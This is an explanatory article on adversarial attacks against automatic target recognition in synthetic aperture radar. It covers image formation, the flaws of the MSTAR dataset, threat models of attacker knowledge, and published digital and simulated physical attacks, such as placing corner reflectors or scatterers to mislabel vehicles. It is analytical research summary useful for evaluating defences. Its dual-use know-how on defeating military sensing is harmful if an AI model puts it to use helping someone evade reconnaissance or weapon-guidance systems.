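# What attackers must know to fool automatic target recognition: threat models for radar and other sensors

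## How does a radar recognise a target, and how can it be fooled?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns a class, such as a vehicle type, to an object in sensor data. Its main uses are military, in reconnaissance and weapon guidance, though researchers have also tried it for border security and for spotting people on railway tracks. Early radar operators did this by ear, learning to tell a bomber from a fighter by listening to the returned signal as sound. Later systems compared measured features with a library of known targets, and over the past decade neural networks have largely replaced those systems. The trained model in an ATR system, called the recogniser, takes in an image or a signal, scores each class in its training data, and outputs the class with the highest score.

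A well-documented weakness of neural networks is that a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make the recogniser output the wrong class. How much this threatens a working radar depends on whether an attacker must know in advance where the radar will be, how it forms its images, and which recogniser classifies them. Most of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path into an image, and the attacks are hard to understand without some idea of how that image is formed.

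### From echoes to an image

A radar transmits a pulse of microwaves and records the echoes. The pulse travels at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after a time t came from an object at a distance, or range, of ct/2, half the round trip. *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Meyer, 2025) explains that two objects give separate echoes only if their ranges differ by more than half the length of the pulse. Very short pulses are impractical, so most synthetic aperture radars (SARs) sweep the frequency during a longer pulse and compress the echo afterwards. The range resolution is then about c/2B, where B is the bandwidth of the sweep, or roughly 25 cm for a sweep of 591 MHz.

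Resolution along the flight path is harder to get because a radar beam spreads. NASA's *Get to Know SAR* gives the example of a 10 m antenna operating at a 10 cm wavelength. Its beam spreads by a hundredth of a radian, so from 1,000 km up it covers a patch of ground 10 km across, and everything in that patch at the same range would land in the same pixel.

SAR gets around this by moving the radar. As the radar passes a fixed point on the ground, its distance to that point changes in a predictable way, and the phase of the echo (where the wave is in its cycle) tracks the change to a fraction of a wavelength. Every point therefore has its own phase history. To fill in one pixel, a computer undoes the phase history that a reflector at that spot would have produced, then adds up the echoes from all the pulses. Echoes from that spot add in step, and the others mostly cancel. In NASA's example,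 this process, called focusing, simulates an antenna 10 km long and brings the theoretical resolution down to 5 m.

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study of attacks on SAR recognisers, describes the same chain in four steps. The platform transmits identical pulses along its path. Objects in the scene scatter them. The receiver removes the carrier wave and samples the echoes into a matrix, with time within a pulse on one axis and position along the path on the other. A focusing algorithm then turns the matrix into an image. All of this processing is linear, so the image of a scene with an extra object in it is approximately the image of the scene plus the image of the object. Researchers rely heavily on this because it lets them simulate the object alone and add it to a recorded image, without flying a radar. The sum is only approximate because a real object also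 blocks waves and bounces them off its neighbours.

A SAR image does not look much like a photograph. Each pixel sums the echoes from many small scatterers, and these echoes happen to reinforce or cancel one another, giving the image a grain called speckle. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that only an experienced observer can pick out the subtle differences between SAR images of targets. This difficulty is one reason to automate target recognition. It also helps an attacker, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, because a change to the image need not be subtle if hardly anyone can read the image.

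### The viewing angle

The viewing angle, which many papers call the aspect angle, describes the direction from the target to the radar. It consists of two angles, azimuth and incidence. For a tank on flat ground, the azimuth is the radar's direction as seen from above, measured clockwise from the tank's front, from 0° to 360°. A radar directly ahead of the tank is at 0°, and one to its right is at 90°. The incidence is the angle between the vertical and a straight line from the tank to the radar. It is 0° for a radar straight overhead and 90° for one on the horizon.

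Many papers give the depression angle instead of the incidence angle. It is measured downwards from the horizontal at the radar and, over flat ground, equals 90° minus the incidence, so a depression of 15° is an incidence of 75°. Others use the grazing angle, measured upwards from the ground, so an incidence of 60° is a grazing angle of 30°, as the satellite operator ICEYE explains in its manual. The look angle is measured between the antenna's direction and straight down. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* treats it as equal to the incidence only when the Earth's curvature and the slope of the ground can be neglected. Radar engineers also use "azimuth" for the flight direction, which is unrelated to the direction the tank faces.

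The viewing angle matters because at these wavelengths a metal panel behaves rather like a mirror. It sends a strong echo back when it faces the radar or forms a corner with another surface, and otherwise deflects most of the energy elsewhere. As the vehicle turns, some bright spots fade and others appear. Lemeire and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to locate vehicles in SAR images. Drawing a box around the brightest region is unreliable because only the side facing the radar returns much energy.

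The vehicle casts a radar shadow on the ground behind it, where the pulses cannot reach. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height times the tangent of the incidence angle, so a vehicle 2.5 m tall casts a shadow of about 9 m at 75° and 2.5 m at 45°. The tops of tall objects also shift towards the radar in the image because their echoes arrive early, and this shift grows as the radar moves closer to overhead.

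Recognisers trained on one set of angles do poorly on others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a set of SAR images of 40 civilian vehicle types and trained ten networks on azimuths from 0° to 60° only. On the remaining azimuths, the best network reached 29.0% accuracy. The network that did best when training and test angles matched fell from 96.4% to 26.4%. Part of the drop comes from having less than a third as many training images, but the pattern across azimuths suggests that the angle itself also matters. Most of the networks did best on the sector from 300° to 360°, next to the one they had trained on. Accuracy partly recovered for several networks on the side directly opposite the training sector, perhaps because a boxy vehicle turned half way round has a similar outline. Accuracy fell far less when the frequency band or the polarisation (the orientation of the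 transmitted and received waves) changed, with the best networks still scoring 89.2% and 84.6% respectively.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested the effect of depression angle by training networks on the same vehicles with 230 images per class, regardless of the mix of angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding training angles without adding images did not help.

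A corner reflector's echo is, within limits, much less sensitive to viewing angle than a vehicle's. The reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, like the corner of a room. Each plate reverses one component of the wave's direction, so after three bounces the wave heads straight back to where it came from. Engineers use these reflectors to calibrate radars because they are cheap, passive and very bright for their size. *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing* (Doerry, 2008) reports that a reflector with triangular plates and one-foot edges has a peak radar cross-section (a measure of echo strength, in units of area) of 20.5 decibels relative to a square metre, or about 110 square metres, at a wavelength of about 2 cm.

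A corner reflector looks bright from only about a quarter of the compass. Its two upright plates meet at 90°, and a radar outside that opening faces the back of a plate, where the three-bounce path does not exist. Inside the opening, the echo is strongest along the central direction. Doerry calculates that with triangular plates it stays above half its peak power over nearly 50° of azimuth. Square plates give a brighter echo over a narrower range of angles. Over perfectly reflecting ground, a raised reflector can also look about a third brighter or dimmer than the formula predicts, depending on tiny changes in angle. Most of the simulated attacks add these reflectors to a scene.

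### MSTAR, and what 99% means

Nearly all of those attacks use images from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) dataset, which came out of a 1990s programme of two US military research bodies, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It covers ten types of military ground vehicle: tanks, armoured carriers, artillery, an air-defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. An airborne radar with a resolution of about 30 cm imaged each type from all sides, in azimuth steps of roughly 1°. Each image shows one vehicle near the centre, on open ground. By Liu and colleagues' count, more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on MSTAR.

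Its coverage of incidence is much thinner, with only four values (75°, 73°, 60° and 45°), and only three of the ten vehicle types appear at the last two. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual test, in which networks are trained on 2,747 images at a depression of 17° and tested on 2,425 images at 15°, a change of only two degrees. Lemeire and colleagues instead divided the images 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets, and their five recognisers scored between 98.8% and 99.7%. If such a split is random, it puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, because images of the same vehicle at neighbouring azimuths look almost alike. Shaya avoids random splits for this reason.

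The larger problem is that the ground around a vehicle can reveal its class, because all the images of a given class show the same physical scene from different angles. Researchers have known this since 2004, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists it among the data set's major flaws. Shaya measured the effect with a modern network, which scored 99.1% on full images. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel image and trained and tested again. This removed the vehicle and left a frame of background 16 pixels wide, but accuracy was still 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

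That experiment proves that the background contains information that identifies the target. A network given the whole image might still not use it, because the vehicle alone was enough for 98.5% accuracy. Other work provides most of the missing evidence that networks do use the background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the target, shadow and background contributed to each decision, and found that networks overfit to the background. Earlier experiments that Shaya summarises also suggest this. In one, removing the background from the input of an already trained classifier cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, though blank pixels were also new to the network. In another, swapping in a different background reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

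The newer ATRNet-STAR images, which span several kinds of terrain, show more clearly how a network performs in a new place. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on the terrain it had trained on and 22.8% on terrain it had not. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new terrain to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. Gaps in the training library also cause errors. When a vehicle type had no training images within 45° of the test depression angle, but most other types had images at that angle, the network assigned 89.5% of that type's images to one of those other types. An operator would see the name of a known vehicle, with no sign of an error.

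So 99% accuracy on MSTAR shows that a network can separate ten particular vehicles within one data collection, but it is very little evidence of performance in the field. Attack results on MSTAR are also harder to interpret, because the attacks were tested on networks with these tendencies. It is unclear whether this makes attacks look easier or harder than they would be in the field. For example, a network that relies on the ground beside a vehicle may be unusually easy to fool by putting something there.

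### Adversarial examples and the fooling rate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, so that the recogniser's label changes. Write F for the recogniser, x for the original image, y for its true class and δ for the change. The attacker looks for a δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ y, with the size of δ at most ε.

Without the limit ε, the problem would be trivial, since anyone can defeat a recogniser by replacing the whole image. Three ways to measure the size of a change are the largest change to any single pixel, the number of pixels changed, and the square root of the summed squared changes. None of these fits a physical attack well. Peng and colleagues point out that a real object adds a smeared bright spot, not a faint pattern over the whole image, so they limit the number of added scatterers instead.

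An attacker with full access to the recogniser (a white-box attacker) can find δ using the same mathematics that trained the network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes its brightness by ε in that direction. Stronger versions repeat this in smaller steps.

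Researchers still disagree about why such small changes work. One hypothesis is that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, which would let many tiny changes add up to a large effect. Suppose a toy recogniser multiplies each of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 image by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 3.3. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.03. Peng and colleagues list competing explanations, including that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the space of possible images that training never reaches.

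Most papers score an attack by its fooling rate, the share of correctly recognised samples that the recogniser gets wrong once attacked. If a recogniser labels 90 of 100 images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90, the fooling rate is 45/90, or 50%. The other ten images are excluded because the recogniser got them wrong even without the attack.

Papers measure the rate differently. Lemeire and colleagues compute it for each vehicle class and average the ten results, which can hide a class that resists the attack almost completely. Peng and colleagues test on 1,000 images, a hundred per class, that all eight of their networks recognise correctly before the attack. Using the same images makes the networks easier to compare, but it excludes any image that even one network misclassified, and those may well be the easiest images on which to fool the others.

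## What must a threat model for target recognition state?

A fooling rate means little without a description of the attacker who achieved it. If an attack works 90% of the time for someone who has a copy of the recogniser and the aircraft's flight plan, that rate doesn't show what someone with neither could do. A threat model is a written description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what limits them.

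The general vocabulary comes from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by NIST, the US standards agency. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of this applies to radar. The main gap is that the taxonomy covers what an attacker may know about the model but not about the sensor that feeds it.

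### The goal

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into stopping a system from working, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information from it. Fooling a recogniser is the second of these. An attack that does this by changing the input to a trained model is called evasion, whereas poisoning tampers with the training. An evasion attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

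Nearly all the SAR experiments measure the untargeted kind, which is the easiest. If the recogniser labels a T-72 tank as a T-62, that counts as a full success, although both are tanks and an operator might well respond to them in the same way. In one example, Peng and colleagues' 2022 attack made a network label a rocket launcher as a tank with 97% confidence. Whether that helps the launcher's owner depends on how the enemy responds to tanks. An owner who wants the vehicle to pass for a civilian truck has a harder problem, because only one wrong label will do.

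Two further goals are to make the system miss a real vehicle or report one that isn't there. Both concern detection, the step in which the system searches a large scene for objects to label. A recogniser trained on MSTAR assigns every image one of ten vehicle names and has no "nothing here" option, so experiments on it cannot show whether an attack makes a vehicle disappear. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors as harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat the classification in several overlapping boxes of different sizes.

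*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a hypothetical force with more images than people can check, where staff review only what the software flags. If the software misses a vehicle, nobody looks at it. False targets take up the reviewers' time until they stop trusting the software. The paper analyses only attacks that hide objects.

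### Capability: editing the image or changing the scene

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the source code and the test data. The fifth is the ability to query the model and see its answers, and the sixth concerns whether the attacker can also choose the labels on training samples. Evasion requires control of the test data, meaning whatever the finished model receives. For a radar, editing an image file and placing a piece of metal in a field both count as control of the test data, though they are very different acts.

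Peng and colleagues (2022) distinguish digital attacks, which feed an altered image straight into the network, from physical attacks, which must still work when the victim's own sensor captures the image. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) is a digital attack that warps the SAR image by moving a set of control points, and it is hard to see how an object on the ground could produce the same distortion.

To edit the image, an attacker must reach it at the sensor or on its way to the recogniser. The RAND team point out that this means breaking into the other side's computer network, and that an attacker who has done so could also launch more destructive attacks. They therefore assume that the attacker must change the physical scene. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, rule out digital access because breaking into a SAR system is hard.

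RAND's argument is good but not conclusive. An intruder who wants to stay hidden may prefer a small change to a destructive one, and Zhang and colleagues mention that an intruder could manipulate data subtly while keeping access to the network. Even so, that intruder would rarely need an adversarial example. Pasting empty ground over the vehicle would fool the software and any person who checked the image, and changing the label in the output would take no knowledge of the recogniser. Adversarial pixels are the natural choice only for an intruder who can alter images slightly, cannot alter results, and has to get past a human who would notice a bigger change.

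Digital tests are still useful for estimating the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying attackers with full knowledge, and the RAND team call digital delivery with full knowledge the attacker's best case. Any change a physical object makes to the image is one that someone could also make digitally. If no digital change up to a given size fools the recogniser, no physical change up to that size will either.

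Failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists, so a guarantee needs a mathematical proof or at least a very thorough search. Digital tests also usually allow only a tiny change to every pixel, whereas a corner reflector changes a few pixels by far more than those tests cover. In 2022, Peng and colleagues found that training a network to resist the usual digital attacks gave it almost no protection against simulated scatterers.

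Simulated physical attacks fall between digital attacks and real ones. They add an object's calculated echo to a recorded image, with varying amounts of physics in the calculation. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, call much of this work "pseudo-physical" because it applies a model of radar scattering to a finished two-dimensional image and leaves out the process that formed the image. Lemeire and colleagues do simulate that process, from the pulse to the focused picture, but report that nobody has published a validated test with a real radar in flight. A threat model that grants only physical access therefore describes what the attacker is supposed to do in the field, even though the experiment behind it still only adds numbers to pixels.

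### Constraints

Most research on adversarial examples limits the size of the change to some ε, often chosen so that a person wouldn't notice it. Physical attackers face other limits, such as how many objects they can carry, where those objects can stand, and whether the vehicle still works afterwards. The closest match in the NIST taxonomy comes from computer security, where an attacker disguising malicious software has to find a working program that produces the measurements they want, because they can't set the detector's measurements directly. Similarly, a physical attacker has to find an arrangement of real objects that produces the pixels they want.

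Ye and colleagues show how a constraint can depend on what the attacker knows. They require every added scatterer to sit on the vehicle and rule out positions in the radar shadow behind it, where an object would hardly show. The shadow also moves when the radar does, so an attacker must know the viewing angle to predict where it will fall. Objects fixed to the vehicle also have the advantage of moving with it. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that the best position for a reflector may block a sight or a moving part, which their calculations don't account for.

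### Knowledge: six items, of which "white-box" covers one

Vassilev and colleagues describe three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the machine-learning system, including its design, training data and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to send it queries. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know a network's design but not its weights, or have data similar to its training data. Zhang and colleagues at RAND also treat white-box and black-box as the ends of a spectrum, and tested five points along it using ordinary photographs.

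The taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker uses only the interface that ordinary customers have. That holds for a cloud service, where recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but not for a military radar. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that such high-stakes systems don't allow cloud access. To make a single query, a vehicle's owner would have to set out some objects, wait for an aircraft to pass, and then somehow find out what the recogniser had output.

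All three levels concern the model. To see what they miss, write S for the scene with the vehicle in it, P for the objects that the attacker adds, v for the viewing angle and s for the sensor specifications. Let O be the imaging process, which turns a scene into an image. Since the image of a scene with extra objects is roughly the sum of two separate images, a physical attack succeeds when

F( O(S, v, s) + O(P, v, s) ) ≠ y,

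where F is the recogniser and y the true class, as before. Lemeire and colleagues start from essentially this condition. Knowing F makes someone a white-box attacker in the sense that most SAR papers use. It does not give them S, v or s.

The first item of knowledge is the recogniser, F, which includes the network's design and weights and any cropping or rescaling of the image beforehand. The training data is a separate item, although NIST's definition of white-box includes it. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the attack without the training data, but one who lacks them needs that data, or something like it, to train a surrogate, which is the attacker's own stand-in for F. In their 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues object that earlier SAR studies nearly always gave the attacker either the real recogniser or the data that trained it.

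The sensor specifications, s, affect both images in the sum because they determine how bright an object looks and how far its echo spreads across the pixels. These specifications can be hard to obtain. Lemeire and colleagues found the radar's frequency, bandwidth and polarisation in MSTAR's files, but had to estimate the pulse length, aircraft speed, pulse rate and sampling rate from similar radars. An attacker would not have such files for an enemy's radar.

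The viewing angle, v, also affects both images. NIST's taxonomy mentions it, but as a disturbance that an attack must work despite. For this it gives expectation over transformation, which optimises one attack for its average effect over many possible conditions. This is sensible for an attacker who doesn't know the angle, but the taxonomy has no place to record whether the attacker knows it.

The time of observation determines which S and v apply, although it doesn't appear in the formula. A reflector can stand in a field for a week if the vehicle doesn't move, but Lemeire and colleagues warn that someone has to realign the reflectors if the vehicle shifts relative to its surroundings. Transmitters that send false echoes are more demanding, and according to the RAND team, these transmitters require highly accurate tracking of the radar.

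The last item is the target's own position and appearance, S. An attacker who owns the vehicle still needs a radar or a good simulation to learn how it looks to someone else's radar. Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that owning the vehicle gives the attacker this information, but they also show that simulated images differ visibly from real ones of the same target. They attribute the differences to limits in the electromagnetic calculations and to differences in how the data were turned into an image.

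These items vary independently, so one label can't cover them. The attacker in the 2024 paper is black-box and has neither the recogniser nor any real radar images, but does have a set of simulated images that match the real ones one to one. The paper assumes this match for simplicity and treats the unmatched case separately. A matched pair presumably shows the target from the same direction, so this attacker knows the geometry of each image but nothing about the recogniser. Lemeire and colleagues assume almost the reverse, a white-box attacker who doesn't know the viewing angle.

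| Attack | Recogniser | Viewing angle | Image of the target | Access in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Known | Known | The image under attack | Simulated physical |
| Ye and colleagues, 2023 | Known | Known | The image under attack, with the vehicle's pixels marked | Simulated physical |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Unknown | Matched through paired images | A simulated twin of the image under attack | Digital |
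| Lemeire and colleagues, 2025 | Known | Unknown | Other images of the same vehicle in the same place | Simulated physical |

### Assumptions that often go unstated

Some of the assumptions that most favour the attacker never appear in a threat model because they come with the data set. The biggest is that the attacker has a clean image, recorded without the added scatterers. Both Ye and colleagues and the 2022 attack start from an MSTAR image, add simulated scatterers, and adjust them until the recogniser's output for that image changes. In the field, the attacker would need the image that the enemy's radar would have recorded on the same pass without the scatterers. Nobody can have that image, because the radar records the pass with the scatterers in place.

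When Lemeire and colleagues gave their attacker the exact angle, fooling rates reached 99.2%, but they scored each arrangement on the same image they had used to find it. A fairer test would find the arrangement on one image and score it on another. An attacker could use an image from an earlier pass, but the speckle would differ, and so might the ground if it had rained. Lemeire and colleagues add that earlier physical attacks had also implicitly worked at a single angle.

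Their main experiment avoids that problem but makes a milder assumption of the same kind. They find each arrangement using images taken about every 10° around the vehicle, then test it on the images in between. Since MSTAR shows each class in only one place, an attacker who doesn't know where the radar will be still has the radar's images of the spot where the vehicle is parked, taken from all around it.

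Another hidden assumption is that the attacker knows the target's exact position in the image. Ye and colleagues take it from a published overlay that marks every MSTAR pixel as vehicle, shadow or background. Lemeire and colleagues computed a box around each vehicle, because the vehicles sit slightly off-centre by differing amounts and a pattern fixed to the pixels would shift relative to them. A real reflector bolted to a truck stays in place on the truck, so a real attacker avoids part of this problem. However, an operational system also has to find the truck in a wide scene and crop the image around it. A bright object beside the truck could shift that crop, which could help or hurt the attack, and tests on MSTAR images don't capture this because the images are already cropped.

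A threat model must also state signal strength. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so nobody can tell from the data how bright a reflector of a given size should look next to a tank. Lemeire and colleagues chose a scale on which a 30 cm reflector, seen from its best direction, peaks at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels. That seems reasonable, but it is assumed rather than measured, and their fooling rates depend on it. Ye and colleagues reused the range of amplitudes from the 2022 attack.

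### One parked truck under three threat models

In an invented example, a radar aircraft will image a truck in a field once tomorrow. The truck's owner has a few reflectors and will accept any wrong label. The three possible owners, Alice, Bob and Carol, have the same truck and reflectors but know different things.

Alice has a copy of the recogniser, the radar's specifications, the flight plan and an image that the same radar took yesterday from the direction it will use tomorrow. With these, she can calculate everything in the formula. For any arrangement of reflectors, she simulates their echo, adds it to yesterday's image and runs the recogniser to get a score. Say the best arrangement cuts the score for "truck" from 95% to 10%. That estimate could be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate or tomorrow's image differs from yesterday's. She can't calculate the score if the pilot approaches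 from 30° further round, because she could simulate the reflectors from there but has no image of the truck from that side.

Bob has the recogniser, the specifications and images of the truck from 36 directions, one every 10°. He doesn't have the flight plan. He can repeat Alice's calculation for each direction and look for the arrangement that raises the average loss the most:

(1/36) × the sum, over i = 1 to 36, of L( F( O(S, vᵢ, s) + O(P, vᵢ, s) ), y ),

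where L is the loss, as before. Suppose his best arrangement works from 24 of the 36 directions. That gives him a two-thirds chance only if the aircraft is equally likely to come from anywhere. If the 12 failures lie side by side, in the 120° facing the enemy's airfield, his real chance may be close to zero. The recogniser can't tell him which it is, because the answer depends on the flight.

Carol has the flight plan, the specifications and yesterday's image, but neither the recogniser nor its training data. She can produce the same altered images as Alice, but she can't test them on the recogniser. At best, she can train a surrogate on her own images and find an arrangement that fools it. If she trains five surrogates and fools all five, she has some reason to expect success, but she still doesn't know how often the arrangement would fool the real recogniser. She may not learn the result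 even after the flight.

A paper would call Alice and Bob white-box attackers and Carol a black-box attacker, although Carol knows far more than Bob about what the radar will see. The aircraft's operators would also want to know that keeping the flight plan secret would spoil Alice's and Carol's calculations but not Bob's, which the labels leave out.

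## What can an attacker do who knows the viewing angle?

An attacker who knows the viewing angle knows which side of the vehicle will face the radar, where its shadow will fall and which way to point a reflector. Nearly all published attacks on SAR recognisers assume the attacker knows at least this much, and most also assume access to the recogniser and the finished image. The attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker may change the pixels, the objects around the vehicle, the vehicle's surface or the radar signal.

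### Changing the pixels

Most digital attacks build on the fast gradient sign method and repeat its step with a smaller size:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + a · sign( ∇L( F(xₖ), y ) ).

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, a is the step size, and the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1. *FACTUAL* (2024), a paper on making SAR recognisers more robust, calls the multistep version projected gradient descent. After each step, if a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, the attacker moves it back to that limit.

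Researchers suspected early on that radar would be vulnerable. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, 2018) used simulated echoes from 3D objects and pointed out that one target can produce very different signatures, which an adversary could exploit. From about 2020, several groups ran attacks designed for photographs on SAR images. Peng and colleagues reviewed that work and report that more complex networks tended to be more vulnerable and that images made to fool one network often fooled others. The wrong labels were also concentrated in a few classes. For instance, most attacked images of the D7 bulldozer were classified as one of the same three vehicles, whichever attack or network the researchers used.

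In 2022, Peng and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest image change that fools a network, fooled eight networks 99.8% of the time on average. After a mild blur, the same altered images fooled them only 0.2% of the time. An attacker who can edit the image and knows exactly how it will be processed can fool almost any of these recognisers, but one unexpected processing step may undo the attack.

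More recent digital attacks are designed to be both effective and hard to notice. *SRAW-Attack* warps the image by moving nine control points, arranged in a three-by-three grid, and uses the gradient to determine where they go. The centre point, on the vehicle, may move only slightly, while the eight around it may move further, which exploits the recognisers' reliance on background. The attack fooled eight networks 78.6% of the time on average, against 74.1% for the best of the eight alternatives.

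Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, treat deception and realism as competing goals. They measure deception by the recogniser's accuracy after the attack, and realism by LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Their search returns a set of compromises where improving one goal worsens the other. They then use a detection network to find where the changes become noticeable. At their chosen compromise, accuracy fell to 28.8%, with an LPIPS of 0.407. Their underlying attack reduced average accuracy to 9.0%, so making the images more realistic appears to weaken the attack considerably.

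*SRAW-Attack* also relies on LPIPS, on which it scores 0.293. LPIPS is an odd measure for radar because its designers calibrated it on people's judgements of ordinary photographs. A low score doesn't show that a radar analyst would miss the change, or that a radar could have formed the image.

### Why a pixel pattern may match no object

Even a very small object appears in a SAR image as a bright spot with fainter ripples, called side lobes, whose shape depends on the radar's bandwidth and the length of the flight path. An object therefore can't brighten one pixel without changing its neighbours. A gradient attack usually produces a fine pattern of brighter and darker pixels that lacks this spot-and-ripple structure.

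Darkening a pixel is also difficult, because an added object can do it only by blocking the waves or by returning an echo that is out of step with the one already there. Warping is harder still, since the echoes from a whole patch of ground would have to arrive at slightly wrong times. *SRAW-Attack* says that carrying out its distortion physically "remains challenging" and suggests that false radar signals might one day do it.

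A digital attacker can also set far more values than a physical one. Most of these experiments use the central 88 by 88 pixels of an MSTAR image, which gives a digital attacker 7,744 values to set. The best-known simulated physical attacks use a scattering model in which each added object has seven parameters, so an attacker with three objects has 21.

### Adding scatterers to the scene

In 2022, Peng and colleagues published the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), which searches over those few parameters instead of pixels. They credit Dang and colleagues with the first such attempt, in 2021, which fooled a two-class recogniser 42% of the time.

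SMGAA uses the attributed scattering centre model. At high frequencies, the echo from a complicated object is close to the sum of echoes from a limited number of points and edges, called scattering centres. For one of them, the model gives

E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp[ −j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ) ] · sinc[ (2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀) ] · exp( −2πfγ sin φ ).

E is a complex number that gives the strength and phase of the echo, f is the frequency, φ is the direction to the radar at a given moment of the pass, c is the speed of light and j is the square root of −1. The amplitude A sets the overall strength.

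The next factor describes how the strength varies with frequency relative to the centre frequency, f₀. Its exponent, α, is 1 for a corner reflector, 0 for a sphere and −1 for diffraction from a sharp corner. This factor hardly matters for MSTAR, whose radar sweeps only about 3% to either side of 9.6 GHz. When Peng and colleagues changed α in finished attacks, the fooling rate stayed the same.

The first exponential fixes the scatterer's position, with x measured along the line of sight and y across it. Moving a scatterer a distance x further away adds 2x to the round trip and so shifts the phase by 4πfx/c. The phase changes at a rate that depends on x as the frequency sweeps, and at a rate that depends on y as the radar moves along its path. A Fourier transform picks out these rates, so it can place the scatterer in the image.

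The sinc factor, where sinc(u) = sin(u)/u, describes long scatterers such as edges and cylinders. L is the scatterer's length and φ₀ is the direction it faces. The echo is strongest when φ = φ₀ and first drops to zero when |sin(φ − φ₀)| = c/(2fL). For an edge one metre long at 9.6 GHz, these zeros are only 0.9° to either side of φ₀. A point-like scatterer has L = 0, which makes this factor 1. The last factor, which contains the constant γ, makes the echo from point-like scatterers depend slightly on direction.

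φ covers only the short arc that the radar flies while it collects one image (2.9° in Peng and colleagues' settings), not the viewing angle. The axes depend on the viewing angle, because x points along the line of sight for that pass. From 30° further round, the same object would have a different x, y and φ₀. The search also considers only long scatterers that face the radar to within about 1.5°. If an attacker set out a one-metre edge for one direction and the radar passed 3° further round, the edge would return almost none of the expected echo.

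To turn the formula into an image, SMGAA evaluates it on a grid of frequencies and directions, resamples the results onto a rectangular grid, tapers the edges to weaken the side lobes and applies an inverse Fourier transform. It then adds the resulting bright spots to the clean MSTAR image. The attacker looks for the parameters Θ that maximise

L( F( x + I(Θ) ), y ),

where x is now the clean image and I(Θ) is the simulated image of the scatterers.

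The search begins with 100 random guesses, with the scatterers' starting positions drawn from the vehicle and shadow pixels. For each guess, the attacker calculates how the loss would change with each scatterer's brightness, position, length and orientation, just as a digital attacker does for pixels. The attacker then changes each parameter by a random amount in the direction that should raise the loss. If the loss doesn't rise, the attacker still keeps the change half the time, which helps the search escape from mediocre arrangements. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest pixel of the vehicle. The search stops after 90 rounds, or earlier if the recogniser's score for the true class drops below 10%, and returns the best of the 100 guesses.

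With one scatterer, the fooling rate averaged 53.7% over eight networks. It rose to 77.1% with two scatterers and 87.2% with three. The rate varied a good deal between networks. A single scatterer fooled AlexNet, an old and fairly simple network, 67.3% of the time, but fooled MobileNetV2, a newer one designed for small devices, only 39.5% of the time.

These averages combine types of scatterer that differ widely in effectiveness. In a smaller test on 100 images, long scatterers fooled the networks 57.5% of the time, while point-like ones, which include corner reflectors, did so about 22% of the time. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to long scatterers altering more pixels. The most effective scatterers also require the most exact knowledge of the viewing angle, so the averages are a poor guide to what an attacker with a few corner reflectors could do.

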